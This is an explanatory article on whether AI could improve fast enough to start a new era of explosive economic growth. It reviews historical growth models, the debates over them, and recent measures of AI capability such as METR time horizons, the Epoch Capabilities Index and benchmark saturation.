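# Whether AI could improve fast enough to bring about a new technological regime

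## What a new technological regime would be

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved quickly over the past decade and now write software, draft documents and prove theorems. Economists, computer scientists and the companies that build these systems disagree about whether AI is improving fast enough, or soon could be, to change the rate of technological and economic progress as much as farming and industry did.

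Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, describes two camps. One follows the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology like electricity, the car and the internet. The other expects recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones, until AI far surpasses human ability. Many people hold views somewhere in between. The Stanford economist Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, but that any acceleration of growth will be slow to arrive. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give about even odds that widespread automation will occur and be followed by roughly tenfold faster growth before the end of the century, though they warn against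 placing much confidence in that estimate.

### Regimes and general-purpose technologies

A technological regime is a long period with its own typical rate of technological and economic growth, such as the farming era or the current industrial era. The economist Robin Hanson calls such periods growth modes. Growth rates differ greatly between them. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) relies on estimates of past world output in which annual growth first exceeded 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Output takes about 2,300 years to double at 0.03% annual growth and about 23 years at 3%.

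In the richest economies, growth under the present regime has been steady. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, through wars and the Great Depression. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) describe a "regime of constant exponential growth" and ask under what conditions AI would end it.

A technology can change how everybody lives without ending a regime. Economists call electricity, the combustion engine and the computer general-purpose technologies. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) identify such technologies by three features: firms adopt them widely, they prompt further inventions, and they keep improving. They say these technologies have long-lasting effects on productivity growth. Yet Jones points out that none of the great inventions since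 the 1870s seems to have changed America's long-run growth rate.

Both statements can be true, because a higher level of output differs from a higher rate of growth. Suppose an invention makes an economy 20% more productive and takes ten years to spread. Growth runs a little under two percentage points higher for those ten years and then returns to its earlier rate, while output stays 20% above the path it would otherwise have followed. A general-purpose technology sets off a series of such boosts, so its effect can last for decades. Jones suggests that a steady supply of great inventions may have kept growth from slowing. If so, AI could be the latest of them, and would hold growth at 2% for a while longer.

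The American record is good evidence that an enormous technical advance need not raise the growth rate. Computers now have about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, and growth did not speed up. The record is weaker evidence that nothing ever will raise the rate, because it covers 150 years inside a single regime and so includes no change from one regime to another. Davidson thinks 150 years is too short a period to rule out a further rise, given how much the rate has risen over the whole of history.

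### How fast is explosive?

Growth on the scale of a new regime is usually called explosive growth. Davidson defines it as growth in world output of more than 30% a year, while his former colleague Ajeya Cotra used 20–30%. Both figures are roughly ten times the present rate, an increase about as large as the rise in the growth rate between 1400 and 1900.

Erdil and Besiroglu use a stricter definition, under which growth is explosive only if world output in a given year exceeds 130% of its highest value in any earlier year. Comparing output with its earlier peak avoids counting a mere recovery from a disaster as explosive growth. If output fell from 100 to 60 and then recovered to 90, it would have grown by 50% in one year but would still be below its old peak. They also mean output as measured by statistical agencies working under conditions at least as good as those in rich countries today,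 with new kinds of product included.

The table shows the doubling time, ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*), for different annual growth rates *g*.

| Growth a year | Time to double | Size after ten years (start = 1) | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 | US income per person since 1870 |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 | World output today, roughly |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 | About three times today's world rate |
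| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 | Threshold of explosive growth |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 | Output doubles every year |

Growth could cross the 30% threshold without bringing about a new regime, because a regime has to last. A single year at 30% would cross it, and Erdil and Besiroglu take seriously the possibility that rapid automation produces a surge that then fades. Growth could also stay far below the threshold and still be unlike anything in the record, as it would be if the world economy grew 10% a year for half a century. Some people who doubt explosive growth would accept an outcome in that range, or at least growth above the present trend. *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, takes such a position in its title. It argues in part that output growing by 30% a year would mean food, energy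 and housing growing on a similar scale, while the ordinary forecast is for world population, and eventually output, to decline.

### What "transformative AI" adds

"Transformative AI" specifies a cause, which "explosive growth" leaves open. Karnofsky (2016) introduced the term at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It means AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition concerns what AI causes, whereas the definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence concern what AI can do. AGI usually means AI that can do most or all cognitive tasks about as well as people can, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human abilities. A system could lack many human abilities and still be transformative if the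 abilities it had were enough to cause such a transition.

The definition is weak because its benchmark is unclear. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would be. Open Philanthropy itself reported that most people who met the phrase misunderstood it, partly because it sounds like "fourth industrial revolution", a label for much smaller changes.

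Economists have since proposed more precise definitions. For Trammell and Korinek, AI is transformative once it makes capital (machines, buildings, computers) a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a stricter definition, under which machines must perform every economically valuable task better than humans, without help. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) adopts the same strict definition, and finds that no such transformation has happened and that AI's economic impact outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing has so far been disappointing. The term is also used more loosely. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), includes a modest scenario in which AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. People who disagree about whether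 transformative AI is near may therefore be using different definitions.

### Fast growth and accelerating growth

Fast growth and accelerating growth can each occur without the other. An economy that expands by 30% every year is growing fast, but its growth rate is constant. The world economy's growth accelerated between 1400 and 1900, though for most of that time it was slow by today's standards.

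Exponential growth means a constant growth rate, so each doubling takes the same amount of time. An economy of size 100 that grows by 10% a year reaches 200 after 7.3 years, 400 after 14.5, 800 after 21.8 and 1,600 after 29.1.

In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger. If the same economy again starts out growing at 10% a year, but its growth rate rises in proportion to output, it will be growing at 20% a year at size 200 and 40% at size 400. It reaches 200 after 5 years, 400 after 7.5, 800 after 8.75 and 1,600 after about 9.4. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into ten years. Mathematicians call the ten-year point a singularity.

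Erdil and Besiroglu cover both cases with one equation, in which the increase in output per unit of time, d*Y*/d*t*, is proportional to *Y^c*. If *c* equals 1, growth is exponential. If *c* is greater than 1, growth is hyperbolic; the example above has *c* = 2. When *c* is only slightly greater than 1, growth speeds up slowly. With *c* = 1.1 and the same starting rate of 10%, each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by only about 1.07, so the first doubling raises it from 10% to 10.7%, and the singularity is a hundred years away. A model can therefore predict infinite output and still produce growth that looks ordinary for decades. Jones says of his own simulations that "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!"

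Some authors call growth "explosive" only if its rate rises without limit, which excludes a steady 30%. Here, steady 30% growth counts as explosive because the threshold depends only on speed.

Nobody expects real output to become infinite. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note that frictions in finite systems usually slow growth long before the singularity, producing an S-shaped curve. Fitting a hyperbola to past growth gives little indication of when that slowdown will come. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes how the American writer Henry Adams started from the doubling rate of coal extraction and concluded in 1909 that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

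### How a frontier model is made, and what an elasticity is

Whether AI progress is steady or accelerating depends on what goes into it. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Its developers start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large number of adjustable values. During training, computers run the network over huge quantities of data, mostly text at first, and adjust the values so that its predictions improve. Further training rewards the model for useful answers or for solving problems correctly. Computing power, or compute, also matters when people use the model, because more computation often improves its results on hard problems. Progress can come from more compute, from more or better data, and from better algorithms, which reach the same capability with less compute. Researchers often multiply the growth in compute by the gain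 in algorithmic efficiency and call the product effective compute.

Economists measure how much each of these inputs matters by its elasticity, the percentage change in output that follows from a one percent change in the input. In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's models, output has an elasticity of 0.7 with respect to labour and 0.3 with respect to capital, so one percent more workers yields about 0.7% more output. Doubling the workers but not the machines multiplies output by 2^0.7, or about 1.6, because the extra workers have to share the equipment. Doubling both workers and machines doubles output.

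A related number, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below one, the scarcer input limits output. A factory with a thousand machines and three people to run them, for example, gains almost nothing from another machine. When it is above one, output can keep growing through increases in the plentiful input alone. Trammell and Korinek report that the elasticity between capital and labour is currently no higher than one. For them, the central question is whether AI will raise it above one.

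### The four premises

The case for a new regime rests on four premises:

1. The capabilities of AI systems keep rising fast.
2. AI speeds up its own improvement, by doing a growing share of AI research.
3. Capable AI raises the output of science and of the economy as a whole.
4. Firms, laboratories and governments put it to use quickly.

People who reject the conclusion often accept some of these premises. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) grants that capabilities have grown very fast and will continue to, but expects little change in total growth for a decade or two because the things AI cannot do will limit it. This dispute is over premises three and four, so better benchmark scores will not settle it.

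Premise two gets the most attention because it is the one that could turn fast progress into accelerating progress. In its strongest version, AI progress keeps speeding up even while human labour and computing power stay fixed. Whether this self-sustaining acceleration can happen depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

But the conclusion does not strictly need premise two. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone, so that machines can build more machines, would raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research alone might not. Suppose a machine produces enough in a year to pay for one copy of itself, the economy reinvests 35% of its output, and 5% of the machines wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows by 30% a year, and output eventually grows about as fast, even if the machines never improve. *The Economics of p(doom)* has a similar range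 for a different reason. Once human labour no longer limits output, growth could rise towards the pace at which compute accumulates, historically 20–30% a year. Either would be a new regime with a steady growth rate.

Even if frontier AI stopped becoming more capable, it would still bring change by getting cheaper to use. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and better algorithms together cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold a year. If that continued, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They call the result cognitive industrialisation. This scenario relies heavily on premises three and four, though, because cheap thinking transforms growth only if a shortage of thinking is what limits the economy.

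### Speed and outcome

The labels people use for views on AI tend to mix how fast it will change the world with whether the change will be good. An optimist, in the sense used here, expects fast progress and expects it to go well. A doomer also expects fast progress but thinks it will probably end in catastrophe. A sceptic doubts that AI will transform the world quickly at all. *Making AI Inevitable* groups optimists and doomers together as "transformationalists", who argue openly about whether advanced AI will be a blessing or a curse but share a set of assumptions about how technology develops. It criticises those shared assumptions, so the two groups' agreement about speed is poor evidence that they are right.

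Explosive growth would not determine how people fare, either. In Trammell and Korinek's models, labour's share of income falls towards zero as output grows explosively, and wages may rise or fall. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, without redistribution a narrow group, such as the owners of AI laboratories and data centres, would probably capture the gains.

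AI could be dangerous even if economic growth stays slow. Jones argues that the tasks AI cannot yet do will delay its benefits and may bring its dangers forward, because an economy needs nearly all of its connected tasks to work, and an attacker can do damage by disrupting just one. A person who used AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory could do great harm even in a year when world output grew by 3%.

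## The argument from earlier accelerations of growth

People who expect AI to bring explosive growth often argue that growth has sped up before, so it could do so again. The strength of this argument depends on what caused those accelerations and how reliable the historical figures are.

### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) identified his growth modes by fitting curves in two ways to estimates of world output over the past two million years.

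In his simpler model, total output is the sum of four exponentials. A new mode starts as a tiny, fast-growing part of the economy and eventually outgrows the rest. His preferred model uses three exponentials and adds a parameter for how abruptly each mode gives way to the next. In the fitted model, the move from hunting to farming is abrupt, perhaps because the two competed for the same land, but the move from farming to industry is gradual, perhaps because each helped the other grow.

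| Mode | Doubling time (simpler model) | Dominant from | Doubling time (preferred model) | Dominant from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson extrapolates by assuming that the next speed-up will resemble a past one. In his preferred model, each mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before it. For hunting, the earlier mode is the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the three past ratios gives a next doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. His simpler model gives a range from under three weeks to four years.

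To estimate when the next transition will come, he assumes that the industrial mode will last about as many doublings as an earlier mode did. The simpler model gives 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162, depending on which earlier mode he uses. The preferred model gives 1976, 1996 or 2072, and another way of counting doublings gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

The sample is only three ratios, one of them from biology, and three of the ten dates had already passed when Hanson published. In a later version of the paper, Hanson (2000) claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time of days. He checked the method by refitting both models to data that ended in 1900. The simpler model forecast that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, and output actually grew 37-fold. The preferred model forecast only 22-fold growth, because it dated the industrial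 mode to about 2060 instead of 2020.

### More people, more ideas

Hanson's curves do not depend on any particular cause, but *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) proposed one for the acceleration. An idea takes the same work to invent however many people use it, and in Kremer's model each person has the same small chance of inventing something. A population twice as large therefore has twice as many ideas, and technology improves twice as fast. Better technology raises output from a fixed amount of land, which lets the population grow until income per person falls back to subsistence. The larger population then produces ideas even faster.

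Output is *A* × *p^α*, where *A* is technology, *p* is population and *α* is less than 1 because everybody shares the same land. Income per person is then *A* / *p*^(1 − *α*). For income to stay at subsistence, population must grow 1/(1 − *α*) times as fast as technology. With *α* at two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. Technology grows at the rate *gp*, where *g* is each person's research productivity, so population grows at the rate *gp*/(1 − *α*). The population's growth rate is therefore proportional to its size, which is hyperbolic growth with *c* = 2.

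Population estimates roughly follow this pattern for most of history. In Kremer's data, the world's population grew by 0.0045% a year in 10,000 BCE, when there were 4 million people; by about 0.06% in the year 1, when there were 170 million; by 0.25% in 1500, when there were 425 million; and by 2% in 1960, when there were 3 billion. Over the whole series, annual growth is about half a percentage point higher for each extra billion people.

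Kremer also found a natural experiment. After 10,000 BCE, rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from one another. If more people have more ideas, the larger lands should have ended up more advanced, and by 1500 they had. The Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.4 and Australia 0.03. Tasmanians had no boomerangs or spear-throwers, and the last people on Flinders Island had died out long before. Kremer puts the odds of this ordering arising by chance at 1 in 120.

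That is decent evidence that population matters, but five places are too few to show how much. When Kremer calibrated the model to the Old World, it predicted a population density for the Americas that was about six times too low. The calibration also required research productivity about six times as high as his estimates from world population imply.

### Roodman's hyperbola

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, David Roodman fitted a hyperbolic model to world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He included random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention affects all later output. Starting from output in 2019, the model's median path reaches infinity in 2047, with a 95% range of 2031 to 2063. The chance that output never reaches infinity in the model is about 1 in 10^69.

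That last figure doesn't account for the chance that the model's form is wrong. The date also changes with the choice of model and data. A hyperbola Hanson fitted to his own data goes to infinity in 2004. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues, using population data alone, announced that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, apparently as a joke. But the population growth rate peaked in 1968 and has since halved.

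Roodman tested his model by fitting it to the data up to one date and checking where the next observation fell among its simulations. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile each time, so output grew faster in the nineteenth century than a smooth continuation of earlier history would imply. All four observations since 1990 were low compared with the simulations. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise finds that growth over the past half-century has lagged far behind the long-run trend. The slowdown also counts against Hanson's preferred model, in which the world economy should be moving towards doubling every 6.3 years, or growing by about 12% a year. By Roodman's figures, the world economy took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

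Roodman thinks output would stop short of infinity because innovations take time to spread and the economy may run short of something his model leaves out. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, the model's explosion in output turned into a collapse. He takes the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that an economy that invests in its own technology is unstable and could spike or plunge. If the long-run pattern continues, he considers AI the most plausible cause.

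### Why the acceleration stopped

Growth at the frontier stopped accelerating around 1900, and anyone extrapolating from the earlier trend has to explain why. Davidson points to the demographic transition, which he dates to about 1880, when families began to shrink as countries grew richer. Until then, extra output had led to a larger population. Afterwards, it still funded more machines and research, but these alone were not enough to keep growth accelerating. Growth settled at a rate where the increasing number of researchers just made up for ideas becoming harder to find.

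Kremer had already included such a change in the fuller version of his model. People can have only so many children, so once technology improves fast enough, population growth can't keep up and income per person rises. Above a certain income, population growth slows.

AI could restore the link from output to new ideas if it could replace people in both production and research. More output would then pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and raise output again. Extra children played this role before 1880, but factories can make computers much faster than parents can raise children. Davidson thinks we should then expect growth to accelerate by default, as it did before the transition.

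One mechanism explains both the acceleration and its end, which counts in favour of this account. But the parallel holds only if AI can do nearly every task. People before 1880 could do every task in the economy, so more people meant more of every kind of work. AI systems that could do only some tasks would only partly restore the loop. The same theory implies that, without AI that can do nearly everything, slower population growth will slow the growth in the number of researchers, and therefore in income. Davidson considers both stagnation and explosive growth plausible this century.

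### How much anyone knows about early growth

Nobody measured world output in ancient times. Roodman's series begins with 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year, so the early output figures are mostly population estimates. Hanson and Kremer use the same population estimates for most of the period after 10,000 BCE, and the three studies therefore do not independently confirm one another.

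Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), traced those estimates to their sources. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. In Kremer's data, population grew by about 0.037% a year between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, and by about 0.06% a year from then until 1500. But if the world held 255 million people in the year 1 instead of 170 million, growth would have been 0.042% a year before that date and 0.034% after it, and the acceleration would disappear.

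Kremer partly answers this objection by pointing out that random errors work against his finding, because an undercount makes population look small and its later growth look fast. He also gets similar results from three other sets of estimates. But his argument about random errors doesn't cover a guess that shapes thousands of years of the series.

Garfinkel thinks the Industrial Revolution could have been a one-off event, and that this fits the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who replied to him, accepts that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are probably too noisy to use. He still prefers continuous acceleration because growth clearly kept rising after 1500, when the data are better, and because a model with separate jumps needs more parameters to fit the same points.

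Roodman's test supports Garfinkel on this point, since growth in the nineteenth century was faster than the smooth curve predicts. If the Industrial Revolution was a single event, there is no trend for predicting when the next one will happen. But it would still show that the growth rate can rise about tenfold.

### Hammond's objections to the method

In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond doubts that growth models can support such forecasts. He argues that calibrating them on historical data is often little more than curve fitting, and that economists still disagree about which model best explains why some countries are richer than others.

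Hammond also objects that the simplest models of self-feeding growth are too sensitive to the elasticity of output with respect to capital. Growth is steady if the elasticity is exactly 1, but it dies away if the elasticity is slightly lower, and output goes to infinity if it is slightly higher. He acknowledges that in Erdil and Besiroglu's calculations new ideas make up for a lower elasticity, so growth can be hyperbolic with an elasticity as low as 0.68. But he expects the return on research to shrink as AI workers multiply, much as one more guest worker adds little in a country with an almost unlimited supply of them.

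Increasing returns in one line of business may not add up to increasing returns for the whole economy. A pizzeria may become more efficient as it grows, but its customers eventually tire of pizza and want hamburgers, and ideas about making pizza may not help anyone make those. Kremer's separated lands are some evidence that whole societies do benefit from scale, though those societies made far fewer kinds of goods than modern economies do.

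Hammond favours a model in which productivity has risen by a constant amount each year, so that the percentage growth rate slowly falls. He cites the economist Thomas Philippon, who finds only one break in this pattern in 130 years of United States data, around 1930, after electricity had spread. British data show two earlier breaks, between 1650 and 1700 and around 1830. Hammond expects that if AI causes another break, growth will speed up, perhaps dramatically, and then slow again, but he struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30% a year. His forecast has the advantage of using more recent data than Hanson's, but three breaks are weak evidence for the size of the next one, just as Hanson's three ratios are.

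### Electricity, computers and 2% growth

American growth stayed near 2% a year through the arrival of electricity, industrial chemistry and computers. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate, the economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu disagree about what this record implies for AI. Clancy expects AI to raise growth, but he takes the record as a reason to doubt that growth will become explosive.

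Steam is a harder example for sceptics to explain because it spread during the nineteenth century, when annual growth in income per person rose from 0.5% to 2% on Kremer's figures. The record of great inventions leaving the growth rate unchanged begins after that rise.

Tamay Besiroglu replies that electricity and computers could not fully replace human workers. They made people more productive but did not increase the number of people, which can grow by only a few percent a year. AI that could do human work would remove that limit. He adds that China, South Korea and other Asian economies have grown at double-digit rates. But they were catching up with technology that already existed elsewhere, so their growth is better evidence that an economy can build quickly than that it can invent quickly.

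Clancy answers that machines have been replacing workers for a long time. Cranes replaced dockworkers, and electronic computers replaced people who did sums by hand. Firms could build as many of these machines as they liked, yet growth did not accelerate. A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that 2% growth requires inventors to complete a long list of tasks, and that each task takes 1% more labour every year because inventing gets harder. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, they free just enough people to cover the extra work on the rest, so growth stays at 2% however fast the machines are.

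To break this balance, AI would have to automate tasks much faster than earlier machines did, or automate all of them. Besiroglu agrees, and expects AI to do so. Earlier machines each took over a small part of production and often required costly changes elsewhere, whereas one AI system could take over many tasks at once. Assuming AI that can do most human tasks, Besiroglu puts the chance of at least a decade of tenfold faster growth at 65%, while Clancy puts it at 10–20%.

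On the two historical trends alone, Davidson would neither rule out explosive growth by 2100 nor confidently expect it. He gives more weight to the steady 2% trend when forecasting the near future, because the data behind it are recent and good, and more to the long acceleration when looking further ahead. This is a reasonable way to judge whether a new regime is possible, since growth certainly rose around the Industrial Revolution and could change again. But the historical record is not good enough to predict when a new regime would begin, or that output would double every two weeks. Such forecasts depend on very uncertain ancient figures and, as Erdil and Besiroglu caution, extend growth models beyond the conditions in which anyone has seen them work. The odds for this century depend far more on how much human work AI can take over, which we can't infer from ancient population estimates.

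## How fast AI capabilities are improving

The first premise of the case for a new regime is that AI capabilities keep rising fast, since how much human work AI can take over depends on what it can do. Capability has no natural unit, so researchers have invented ways to measure it. Most arguments about the pace of improvement rely on two measures, the length of the tasks a model can finish and a single score that combines many tests.

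### Measuring progress by task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon. It rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person, and the time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model usually finishes several times faster than the person, so the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model can work alone.

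METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR starts with self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can mark. It then pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful people's times. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates.

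The model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results. If *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. The method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models, and METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that human time strongly predicts whether a model succeeds.

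The table shows some of the leading models since 2023. OpenAI makes the GPT models and o3, and its rival Anthropic makes Claude.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
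| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | too long to measure |

The first five rows come from the January edition of METR (2026). In March METR found a mistake in its regularisation, the part of the calculation that stops a fitted curve from taking an extreme shape. Correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the figures for late 2025 are probably a little high. If horizons double every four months, a 20% reduction is equivalent to a little under six weeks of progress.

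The shortage of long tasks matters more. Of the 228 tasks in the January edition, 31 take a person eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on only five of those. Once a model succeeds at nearly everything, there are too few failures to estimate how its success rate falls as tasks get longer, which is why the range for Opus 4.6 is so wide. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, says she does not take the 12-hour estimate literally, although she now works at METR. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

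METR has since extended the tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents the new results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing *The Information*, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

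### Why the doubling times differ

People quote very different speeds from this series. In METR's January edition, the horizon doubled every 196 days measured from 2019, every 131 days from 2023, and every 89 days from 2024. Over a year, those rates would multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17.

Much of the difference comes from the starting date, because progress was slower in the early years. The horizon doubled about every 174 days between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about every 113 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. A later start better reflects the current pace, but leaves fewer models to estimate it from.

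The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR moved from 170 tasks to 228, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 therefore shortened from 165 days to 131, and the one since 2024 from 109 days to 89, though the models had not changed. Overall, recent estimates of the doubling time are about four months, and 89 days is near the fast end.

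GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, offers a rough check. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours in November 2025, a doubling every seven months predicts a horizon of about 14 hours by then. Doubling every four months predicts 27 hours, and doubling every 89 days predicts 48, somewhat more than a 40-hour working week. The extended suite isn't strictly comparable with the old one, but the seven-month trend now looks out of date. Cotra's January forecast also looks too low. Her median for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and she put only a 20% chance on more than 40.

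The doubling time may not keep shrinking. METR found that an exponential curve fit the data for models released up to March 2025 far better than a hyperbola did. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many people still expect faster-than-exponential growth, because they think a system that can plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should also manage several months. One of his readers objected that a junior developer who can build a large feature in a few weeks isn't necessarily ready to direct a project that lasts years.

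### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research institute Epoch AI has a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). Epoch estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and a capability for each model, choosing the values that best fit all the scores. It can then compare an old model with a new one even if the two were tested on different benchmarks, because other models were tested on both sets. Epoch fixes the scale arbitrarily by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

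| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 |

Lee reports the last score in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was close behind at 164 and led on software. By late November, two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had overtaken both models.

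Epoch AI estimates that progress sped up by 90% around April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. This roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering. Since September 2024, the best score overall has risen by 14 points a year, while the best score among models without this training has risen by 6. GPT-6 Astra scores 16 points above GPT-5, which came out 13 months earlier, so progress on this measure has been roughly steady since the single speed-up in 2024.

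The two measures agree quite well. Naam, a futurist who doubts that an intelligence explosion is near, cites Epoch's rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. A gain of 14 ECI points a year would then mean that the horizon doubles every 4.3 months.

The index mainly covers publicly available models. Once METR counted unreleased models, it found that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled by October 2026, as Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. The second premise concerns how much of that increase is due to AI doing research.

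Whether progress looks steady also depends on the scale. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that one degree Celsius is the same size anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody knows whether one point of AI capability is always the same amount of improvement. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's horizon grew 17-fold, or by 56 minutes. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, it grew 12-fold, or by 11 hours. Whether the second advance was larger depends on whether ratios or hours matter more. Lewis's objection doesn't cast doubt on the order of the models or on how quickly they passed particular tests, but it does mean we can't tell from a straight line on the ECI whether AI's usefulness is growing steadily.

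### Benchmark saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer measure progress. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of very hard mathematics problems, became saturated within 14 months. The best model scored about 5% when the tier came out in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, solving 42 of the 43 problems.

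Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, designed to test how efficiently a system learns something new. It gives models unfamiliar, game-like puzzles, all of which people can solve. The best AI score at its launch in March 2026 was 0.5%. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test.

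The 62.7% score comes from the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. The 99.9% score comes from a Provider Adapter harness, which includes OpenAI's features for managing what the model retains from earlier steps. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra with the adapter needed about half as many actions per level as people did. If customers get the same features, 99.9% is a reasonable estimate of what the product can do. But MindStudio, a software company, notes that OpenAI's launch chart compared this score with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions. The 62.7% score is therefore better for measuring the rate of progress, and a rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months is still very fast.

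These jumps are weaker evidence of acceleration than they seem. If the problems in a test are about equally hard, a model slightly below that level solves almost none of them and a model slightly above it solves almost all, so the score jumps even when ability rises steadily. Both results are therefore compatible with a steady rise in the ECI.

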